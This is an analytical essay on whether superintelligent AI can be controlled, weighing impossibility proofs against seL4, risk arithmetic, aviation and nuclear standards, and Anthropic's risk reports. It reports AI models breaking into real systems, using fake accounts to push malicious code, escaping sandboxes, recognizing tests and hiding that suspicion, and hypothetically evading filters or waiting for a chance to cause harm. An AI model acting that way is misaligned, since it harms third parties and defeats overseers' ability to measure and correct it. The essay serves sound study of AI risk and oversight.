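seL4 can run any program, including a complete copy of Linux. The kernel doesn't inspect a program's code. Each program holds capabilities, which are tokens that let it use particular things in particular ways, such as reading one block of memory. Suppose someone runs HaltHarm, the program from the containment theorem, and its harmful step is to overwrite the memory of the software that controls a medical pump. Without a capability for that memory, HaltHarm can't overwrite it, whichever Turing machine T it simulates first and whether or not T halts. No algorithm can tell for every T whether HaltHarm will attempt the harmful step, but the proof covers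 every T because it is about the kernel.

The proof holds only under certain assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these:

- About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors, and 1,200 lines that start the kernel, are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model says it does, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Any device that can write to memory without going through the processor behaves properly.
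- Secrets leak only through the channels in the model, which leaves out timing. A program might still learn something from how long another program takes.

People also have to assign the capabilities correctly, and the proofs so far cover the kernel only when it runs on a single processor core.

The developers warn that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". According to seL4, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, but people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The same page reports similar results for CompCert, a compiler that also comes with a proof. Researchers tested several compilers with randomly generated programs, and by early 2011 CompCert was the only one they hadn't caught producing wrong code, even after about six years of processor time.

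seL4 therefore refutes the inference that a machine able to run every program can't come with a guarantee. It doesn't show that anyone could verify a superintelligence. Its specification is about which programs can use which parts of a computer, and nobody has a comparable specification of harm to people. If HaltHarm had permission to send emails, and its harmful step was to send a cleverly misleading one, seL4 would let it.

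Size is another problem. Heiser reports that verification work grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work, or 1,100 person-years at the original rate. Machines that write proofs may reduce this work, but they would still need a correct specification.

### What is different about superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues raised the phone example themselves. They write that we can't prove that opening an app won't set off a chain reaction that transmits missile launch codes and starts a nuclear war. They also mention a 1965 story by Arthur C. Clarke in which the world's telephones, once connected, take over society. Yet people use their phones every day, confident "for all practical purposes" that none of this will happen. They reply that we can't assume a superintelligence would be safe in the same practical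 sense, partly because machines that learn can change their behaviour.

This reply is sensible, since a superintelligence could do far more damage than a phone, could adapt, and might look for ways around its restrictions. But none of these differences comes from the theorem, and HaltHarm doesn't learn or look for anything.

*Why They Disagree* makes a similar division in Yampolskiy's case. It labels his premise that an existential mistake allows no second chance as a factual claim. His premise that AI systems will eventually modify themselves is a forecast, and his premise that a self-modifying system can always hide code outside itself is a causal claim. We need evidence to judge each.

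If a failure could kill everyone, people should demand much better evidence of safety than they do for a phone, but the need for better evidence doesn't show that it is impossible to get.

**Adaptation.** A theorem in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) seems to help the defenders. It concerns an automated gate that accepts or rejects the changes an AI proposes to itself. The proof constructs a proposed program that first runs the gate to find out its verdict on that same program. The program then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. So no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and nothing else. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it only has to be right with a probability of two-thirds, because a program that makes no random choices could work through all the gate's possible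 coin tosses and calculate the more likely verdict.

However, like any sound verifier, a gate that rejects this program only misses an improvement. The theorem doesn't imply that it must accept anything harmful.

Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can be reliable if it has a finite list of proposals and judges each by what it does in a fixed number of steps. But every change it accepts can still improve the measured score while making the system worse. For example, suppose a gate tests each version of a program on the same hundred questions. If each new version learns the answer to one of them but forgets the answers to two questions that aren't on the test, the score rises while the program knows less. This is a serious danger for anyone who relies on tests, and it is greater when the tests are a poor match for what people care about.

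Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can certify a fixed system at one moment, but objects that certifying successive versions doesn't provide a lasting certificate, and that a new version might act before anyone had certified it. The makers could, however, refuse to run any version until it was certified. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring a proof for every change a system makes to itself, as the Gödel machine does. seL4's proofs have grown along with its code for more than 15 years, though people chose the changes and made them slowly.

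Phone apps don't usually look for launch codes, but a hostile superintelligence might, and this is the most important difference between them. A superintelligence would probably attack the assumptions behind a proof, not the proof itself. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. Heiser admits that seL4's guarantees no longer hold if an attacker can make the hardware misbehave in this way. But when the American defence research agency DARPA invited people at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference to take over a drone protected by seL4, none succeeded.

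A few days of attempts by human hackers are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Whether it would find a way in depends on the hardware, what it can reach and how much its makers have overlooked. An argument based on these factors would not prove too much, because they don't apply to phones or butlers, but it would also no longer be a proof from computability theory.

### The same limits for the machine

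The objection becomes sharper when the same arguments are applied to machines controlling people. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that no machine, however intelligent, could break the laws of physics or compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Even a quantum computer would only do some of the same computations faster. So a superintelligence couldn't solve the halting problem either, or tell for every possible program whether it was harmless.

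A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, so no algorithm can predict everything people might do. If control requires such an algorithm, then a superintelligence can't control people. Yet many of those who say we can't control a superintelligence fear that it would control us. To hold both views, they need a reason why the machine could manage without perfect prediction but people couldn't. The machine's greater speed or skill might be such a reason, but that would be a premise separate from the proof.

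Some limits on prediction don't depend on what a device can compute. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves that no device inside the universe can correctly predict everything about the universe, whatever the laws of physics are. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives the related result that if two devices can be set up independently of each other, they can't both be able to infer what the other does.

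Suppose two computers, A and B, each have a screen that displays "yes" or "no". We ask A whether B's screen will display "yes", and we ask B whether A's screen will display "no". A is right only if the screens match, and B is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong, even if both are superintelligent. The same is true if B is a person who answers by holding up a card.

This symmetry does not protect people. The theorem rules out perfect prediction in both directions, but a machine could still predict us correctly 99% of the time while we predicted it correctly 60% of the time. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) also points out that any limit on an intelligence constrained only by physics applies to less intelligent beings too.

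The symmetry may matter more when a machine considers building a successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, applies Vinge's principle to a self-improving agent. Like people, such an agent has to rely on abstract reasoning about a successor smarter than itself.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a machine has the same reason to fear a smarter one that people have. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The new machine might dismantle the computer its maker runs on. Giving it the same goal as its maker might not help. If each machine gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two are rivals for the same steel. Salib predicts that machines of roughly human ability would understand the danger before they knew how to avoid it, so they would prefer not to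 improve themselves.

If Yampolskiy had proved that no agent can control a smarter one, Salib's machine would have an even better reason not to improve itself. But that wouldn't make people safe. As Salib says, humans might build a superintelligence without any help from AI. A machine might also ignore the risk or follow orders. AI agents already propose changes to their own components, in systems that people set up.

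### Machines that will never rule the world

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, drew the opposite conclusion from mathematical limits. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that no machine will ever reach human-level intelligence, so there will be no superintelligence to control. The argument has three steps:

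1. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, people would have to emulate the kind of system that produces it.
2. That system, the human brain and body, is a complex system.
3. No mathematical model that a computer can run describes such a system well enough to emulate it.

They define a complex system as one that, like the weather or the stock market, is chaotic, exchanges energy with its surroundings and keeps changing in ways that past data don't capture. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), they compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, as Yampolskiy does with safe superintelligence. They add that nobody could engineer a machine that rivals a crow's mental abilities.

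In a review on Philosophie.ch, the philosopher Jonathan Simon called Landgrebe and Smith's book formidable and full of important insights, but doubted that its argument succeeds. Landgrebe and Smith hold that intelligence requires coping with complex systems, and that machines can't model these systems well enough to cope. Simon asks whether people cope with hurricanes. If they do, they rely on imperfect models, many of which run on computers, so imperfect models are enough. If they don't, then human-level intelligence doesn't require it. So the argument proves too much, because it would also show that humans lack human-level intelligence.

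Simon also distinguishes between copying a particular system and making another of the same kind. People can simulate a typical hurricane even though nobody can predict exactly where a particular one will reach land. Similarly, a machine could be intelligent without reproducing anyone's brain. He adds that computers can already run complex systems, and that neural networks show many features of such systems during training. He ends his review by saying that he is still afraid.

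An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) thought Landgrebe and Smith's book rested strong conclusions on "strong but leaky propositions". The reviewer noted, in partial support of the book, that scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* yet still can't model its behaviour. But the brain does much more than think, and nobody knows how much of it a machine would have to imitate.

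Events have also weakened the case. In 2022 Smith dismissed the impressive outputs of GPT-3, an early language model, as "clever parlor tricks". Four years later, as Lance Fortnow reported, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Smith allowed that machines could outperform people in settings with complete rules, and mathematics is arguably such a setting, but finding a new proof requires much more than following the rules.

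The anonymous reviewer suggested reading the book instead as an argument that alignment, rather than AI, is impossible. People often build things they don't understand, so they might build an intelligent machine too complex for any formal guarantee. That is a reasonable worry about guarantees that depend on modelling the machine's thinking, but some guarantees don't. seL4 can isolate a copy of Linux, with its tens of millions of lines of code, from the rest of a computer, even though nobody has proved what Linux will do.

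## Does control have to be perfect?

Yampolskiy counts it as failure if nobody can ever guarantee that a superintelligence will do no serious harm, because "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at stake.

Yampolskiy is right in the sense that extinction is all or nothing, but its probability can vary, and a machine with a 1% chance of killing everyone would be much safer than one with a 50% chance. He relies on such differences himself when he hopes for "safer AI". He also quotes Yudkowsky, who says an impossibility proof would have to show that no machine can rewrite itself many times and keep its goals with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". Proving that this probability can't be zero wouldn't show that, and none of the theorems about computation, regulation or voting implies that it must be high.

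### Adding up small risks

A better defence of Yampolskiy's claim is that even a tiny risk ends in disaster if it lasts long enough. If the chance of disaster is *p* every year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The table compares the chance of survival under a constant risk and under two falling risks. The risk in the last column is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on.

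| Years | 0.1% every year | 1% a year, halving every decade | 1% divided by the number of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 97% |
| 100 | 90% | 82% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 82% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 82% | 91% |

If the risk halves every decade, the chance of surviving forever is about 82%, even though every year carries some risk. The yearly risks add up to 10% over the first decade, 5% over the next, then 2.5% and so on, so their sum never exceeds 20%. In general, if no single year's risk is 100%, the chance of never having a disaster is above zero if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite number.

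The risks in the last column add up to infinity, so disaster is certain to happen eventually. But people would have a better than even chance of surviving for 10^29 years, and the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable long before then.

Whether a small risk ends in disaster therefore depends on how it changes over time. It might fall as people learn from mistakes, or rise as machines become more capable and more numerous. Suppose one decision in a trillion is catastrophic. The yearly risk is about 0.04% if machines make a million decisions a day, and about 31% if they make a billion.

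The formula (1 − *p*)^*n* also holds only if each year's risk is independent of the others. Suppose instead that a machine has a 50% chance of having the right goals, in which case it never causes a disaster, and that otherwise the risk is 0.2% a year. The risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the chance of avoiding disaster for 1,000 years is 57% instead of 37%. In this case, each year without a disaster makes it slightly more likely that the machine has the right goals.

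### What could keep the risk high

Assuming that the risk halves every decade is optimistic, and even then, more than half of the total chance of disaster would fall in the first ten years. Airlines made flying safer largely by investigating crashes. Nobody could investigate a disaster that killed everyone, so people would have to learn from smaller failures, and there might not be any if the machine was hiding its intentions.

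Having several safeguards helps much less if they fail together. Three safeguards that each fail once in a hundred attacks would all fail on the same attack only once in a million attacks if their failures were independent. But if one attack in a thousand exploits a flaw that all three share, they will all fail together about once in a thousand attacks. Copies of one AI model guarding each other could easily share such a flaw.

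An adversary can also make a rare failure common by searching for it. If a filter misses one dangerous message in a million, a machine with its own copy of the filter could search in private for a message that gets through, and then send only that one. The filter's average failure rate would not measure its chance of stopping that message.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Other industries run dangerous machines without demanding certainty. American and European regulators require that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

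The figure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each an equal share of the rate for systems.

If one superintelligence ran day and night at a rate of one disaster in ten million hours, the yearly risk would be 0.09%, and the chance of avoiding disaster for 1,000 years would be 42%. At one disaster in a billion hours, that chance would be 99%. The higher rate is tolerable in aviation because a crash kills hundreds of people at most, leaving others able to ground similar aircraft.

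The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is that a reactor should suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency set a target ten times stricter for new plants. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total, so at the US benchmark we would expect about two such accidents. Five reactors suffered core damage in the three best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The Fukushima reactors all melted down because the same tsunami knocked out their power supplies, so treating their risks as independent would have badly underestimated the danger.

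Engineers can calculate such frequencies because they have decades of records on valves, pumps and generators. They would have no such records for a superintelligence, and testing alone can't establish very low failure rates even for ordinary software. If a system fails at an average rate of *p* per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is about e^(−*pn*), which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand copies running at once could finish in 34 years, if the tests resembled real use.

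Aviation regulators know this, and they don't ask for a failure probability for software. They require its developers to follow a strict process for specifying, reviewing and testing it. So even in an industry famous for its numerical target, people trust the most complicated part, the software, because of how it was developed.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to help calculate the risk from AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical machines. If a system exceeded some threshold of risk or capability, its developers would have to supply evidence that justified high confidence in its safety.

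The proposal has three components. For an AI that operates the gates of a dam, they might look like this:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. It would cover rainfall, the river and the flow through each gate.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example a water level that stays below 100 metres.
- The verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct. It might prove that the chance of exceeding 100 metres in any year is below one in a million.

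Rice's theorem doesn't rule out safety verification, because a sound verifier can reject any system it can't prove safe. The world model can also allow for every plausible amount of rain instead of predicting the weather, as long as the real amount is among them.

But the proof applies only to the model. The chance of a flood is at most the chance of a flood if the model is correct, plus the chance that the model is wrong. If the proof gives one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the engineers have left out something important, such as a landslide into the reservoir, they can only be sure that the total chance is at most about 1%. Improving the proof to one in a billion would hardly lower that limit. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the same point in 2010 about calculations that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth.

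In a 2024 post on LessWrong, Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that nobody is likely to soon have models good enough to rule out harm to people. This is a serious problem for a machine that advises governments, because its effects depend on how millions of people respond to what it writes. It is less serious for the dam. Dalrymple and colleagues think research could plausibly produce useful guarantees while keeping such systems competitive with others, but a collection of narrow systems might do much less than a superintelligence could.

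In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on these ideas. Machines have since become far better at the verifier's task. Mathematicians began a project in 2024, with five years of funding, to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models formalised the proof in 30 hours. That leaves world models and specifications as the main obstacle.

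### Ratings instead of proofs

The companies that build the most capable models argue from experience and measurement. Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk that its models will act against its wishes and contribute to a catastrophe.

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
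| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the earliest of these assessments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The April assessment, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), explains that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so the company judges the likelihood of an attempt and the likelihood of success separately.

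If each had a one in a hundred chance, both would happen once in 10,000 cases if the model made its attempts at random times, but a model that wanted to do harm would wait until it expected to succeed. Anthropic accepts that a model might in principle behave well for months to avoid being caught, but thinks its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 lacked the ability to hide bad goals so reliably. Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than earlier releases, so the company gave less weight to its good experience with previous models. It also admitted errors in training, monitoring and security that it thought acceptable for Mythos Preview but not for more capable models.

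Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that, if a model had pervasive hidden misalignment, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The remaining risk depends on what probabilities these terms stand for. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 75%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.25%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%, or 18 times as high.

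The report followed a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) linked the change of rating to these incidents, and in September Anthropic said they had made it less certain about the risk.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of the incidents. In each, a Claude model broke into another organisation's real computer systems. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

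The measured rate depends heavily on which transcripts a scan includes. The original scan found one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the wider one found one per 120 million, mostly because it included so many transcripts in which a break-in was never likely. Using Claude in the search may also have caused correlated errors, since a model may overlook the kinds of behaviour that it is prone to itself.

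In a separate incident, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could easily be from 11% to 35%. The rate in ordinary use, with safeguards on, could be very different.

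The evidence on Mythos 5.2 looks better. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model was less likely to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

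This is a large improvement, but to get from 3.1% to the chance of a catastrophe, we would also need to know how often real work offers such an opportunity, how often taking it would lead to serious harm, and how often the safeguards would fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk was still low, but called such ratings "a function of vibes". He thought Anthropic gathered plenty of data and then made an overall judgement, usually a good one. An aviation regulator would want to know how the data led to the rating.

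### Models that suspect a test

Language models can often recognize when they are being tested. In tests used to assess Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it regarded a situation as a test and that this affected something it did. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

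A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always say so in writing. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected a test but didn't mention it in its written reasoning.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but misbehaves in 10% of all other situations. If it detects 43% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 5.7%. If it detects 96%, the measured rate will be 0.4%, although the model is no safer. A company could then measure a fourteenfold improvement from one version to the next that was entirely due to better detection of tests.

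Suspicion could also make a model behave worse. In the four break-ins Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that wrongly believes nothing is real may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. So we can't correct a measured rate just by adding a safety margin. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction.

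Experts can disagree about why models behave well even when they have studied the same ones. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI differed over whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. In earlier tests, AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted. But all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to, so it couldn't rule out that they would behave differently outside the tests.

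The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before release are still necessary but can't be the main safeguard. The institute notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only when Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them while they work, and making developers renew their authorisation. This would provide evidence from real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. It would also let people find and correct small failures, so that the risk could fall over time. But this works only if the early failures are small, and a superintelligence waiting for its best opportunity could make its first visible failure a catastrophic one.

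## What follows for AI risk and for policy?

Suppose that nobody can ever guarantee control of a superintelligence. It doesn't follow that building one would probably end in catastrophe. In the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy himself writes that losing control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk, it just means we are not in charge". Yet near the end he writes that if a superintelligence isn't properly controlled, the consequences will be disastrous for everyone. To get from "no guarantee" to "catastrophe is likely", he needs four more premises:

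1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its aims conflict badly with ours.
3. It has the means to cause a catastrophe.
4. The safeguards fail in practice.

None of the theorems about computation, regulation or voting establishes any of these four premises. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 6%. So two people who accept every theorem can still give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of ten.

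### The four premises

*There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the announcement of Yampolskiy's 2024 book, calls the development of superintelligence "an almost guaranteed event" but advises people not to develop AI without proof that they can control it. He presumably means that superintelligence will arrive unless people change course, so how likely that is depends partly on whether they take his advice.

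On the second premise, he told a reporter that catastrophe is very likely, though not guaranteed, because by default most non-human agents wouldn't share our values (Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book*). He thinks so because, according to the 2022 paper, safe designs are a tiny minority of all possible minds, and the first general AI will be more or less a random draw from the designs that are easiest to build.

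The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed arguments of this kind in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He pointed out that only a tiny share of possible programs can do your taxes, but programmers still manage to write one. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because an accountant can check a tax return. Christiano gave two reasons why selecting a machine with good aims may be harder. People may have no test for whether it did the right thing, and a machine with bad aims might behave well until it could get away with behaving badly.

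The third premise is about means. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that even a superintelligence would often have to wait for experiments. In his model, an agent looking for discoveries picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β*, and otherwise picks one at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. When *r* is 10%, an agent with *β* = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with *β* = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. However small *r* is, the first is never more than nine times as fast, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

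This limit is less reassuring than it sounds. If people's *β* were 0.001, the limit would be 900. The model also assumes that both agents choose from the same hypotheses and take equally long to test one, but a superintelligence might think of better hypotheses or design quicker tests. Luuk accepts that experiments offer much less protection where the machine already has the knowledge to do harm, or where it can run its tests on a computer. He mainly discusses catastrophes that unfold within weeks, so a slower one could still happen even if he is right.

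The fourth premise depends on how often safeguards fail and whether they fail together, and people have to measure both. Christiano expected some correlation among the things that could save us, because a society too incompetent to solve the technical problem would also be more likely to build the AI anyway. He guessed that alignment failures would make the future about 10% worse on average, but said he had made the number up.

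### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy also makes an argument that doesn't depend on any of these estimates. He says the burden of proof is on those who claim the control problem is solvable, and that they haven't met it. If nobody should build a superintelligence until someone has met that burden, nobody should build one now, even if control later turns out to be possible.

This argument is about what to do when we don't know whether control is possible, not evidence that it is impossible. Yampolskiy keeps the two separate in *The uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that we currently have "no idea whether such control is even possible" before giving his own view that people could never fully control AI.

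The lack of a proof that control is possible can still be some evidence that it isn't, depending on how likely we would be to have found a proof if it were. If you think there is a 50% chance that control is possible, and only a 10% chance that someone would have proved it by now if it were, the lack of a proof should lower your estimate to 47%. If you think the chance of a proof by now was 90%, it should lower your estimate to 9%.

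The first figure seems more accurate, because nobody has stated the problem precisely enough to prove much about it. Christiano thinks that clean problems about algorithms usually turn out to be either solvable within about ten years or provably impossible. But in *Why AI risk might be solved*, a summary of that interview and three others, Rohin Shah doubts that AI risk is a clean problem, because people can describe it only with intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something".

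The forum post *The Control Problem* asks what to conclude from two decades of work without a solution. Twenty years is not long for a hard problem, given that mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Do computer scientists check first?

Yampolskiy supports his argument by saying that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before investing in a solution. Computer scientists do sometimes work this way. For example, a programmer who needs a fast exact method may first check whether the problem is NP-hard, and settle for an approximation if it is.

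But many researchers start work without knowing whether they can succeed. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians worked on this for seventy years before Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. In the process, they learned a lot about which equations they could handle. For example, equations with one unknown are easy. Any whole-number solution of *x*³ − 2*x* − 21 = 0 has to divide 21, so there are only eight candidates, and 3 works. Christiano mentions factoring large numbers, where researchers have long made small improvements to their methods without first proving that a fast method exists.

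The practice also wouldn't support a ban. Yampolskiy's stated reason for checking first is to avoid wasting resources. That is a reason to be careful about funding control research, but it has no bearing on whether building the machine would be dangerous.

A proof that at least one superintelligence could be controlled would not make it safe to build superintelligence. The proof might not include that machine's design, and a company about to switch on a different machine would learn nothing from it about whether its own could be controlled. People need good evidence about a particular machine before they switch it on.

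### Irreversible harm and the cost of waiting

The best case for putting the burden of proof on the builders is that they would be risking everyone's lives, most people haven't agreed to the risk, and nobody could undo the result. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Few people would say that the test should have gone ahead unless someone else proved that it would do so. Since 1938, American law has similarly required drug makers to show that their new drugs are safe.

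However, the physicists relied on calculations about a world they understood imperfectly, and drug companies rely on trials, neither of which provides a mathematical guarantee. A burden of proof is reasonable only if a safe product could meet it, and by Yampolskiy's own account, a safe product couldn't meet his. He writes that we can have only probabilistic confidence even in mathematical proofs and software, and he quotes Luke Muehlhauser's warning that we can never be 100% certain our formal reasoning is free of errors. If builders must be certain before the ban is lifted, it will be permanent whatever they discover.

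Delaying superintelligence also has drawbacks. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. But with about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save six million lives on average. On these assumptions, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than that, even if we ignore future generations.

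This calculation supports waiting only if people use the time to learn how to make the machine safer, and if less careful developers wait too.

### From "no proof" to "zero evidence"

The publicity for Yampolskiy's book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, published in February 2024, mixed up claims of very different strength. The publisher wrote in the headline of its announcement that there is no proof that AI can be controlled, and in the first sentence that there is no current evidence that AI can be controlled safely. It also quoted Yampolskiy as saying that no safe design for superintelligence exists. The news site Earth.com used the headline "Zero evidence that AI can be controlled" (*Lawless superintelligence* (2024)).

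These claims differ, because people can have plenty of evidence for something that nobody has proved. There is evidence that people can control some AI, such as the noughts-and-crosses program that Yampolskiy himself calls fully controllable.

Courthouse News opened its report by saying researchers, companies and governments should stop developing artificial intelligence because it can't be safely controlled. It quoted no other researcher, so its readers didn't learn that anyone disputed the argument. The article did mention his milder proposals, such as sorting AI programs into controllable and uncontrollable ones and banning some kinds.

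### A consensus instead of a theorem

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a demand similar to Yampolskiy's but with a different standard. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for doing so and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement later had more than 71,000 signatures.

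The scientific consensus required by the statement wouldn't have to rest on a proof. Scientists reached a consensus that smoking causes cancer from many kinds of evidence, none of which was a proof, and they could do the same about the safety of a superintelligence design. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes the safety condition to require a very low risk, not zero. However, the standard is vague because the statement doesn't specify who counts as a scientist or how many must agree.

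People who disagree about whether superintelligence can be controlled can all sign the call for a prohibition on it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a copy of the launch announcement, quotes several signatories. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power we could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists can never correctly agree that it is safe, and the prohibition should last forever. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, just a requirement for adequate safety measures.

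The announcement also reports a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing a race.

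A small change of wording would weaken the statement considerably. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, calls for consensus that development "can be done safely and controllably". Scientists might agree that a careful team *can* build a safe superintelligence but expect that the leading companies *will* build a dangerous one. In that case, the original statement would keep the prohibition, but the declaration, read literally, would lift it.

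Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

### Alarm without impossibility

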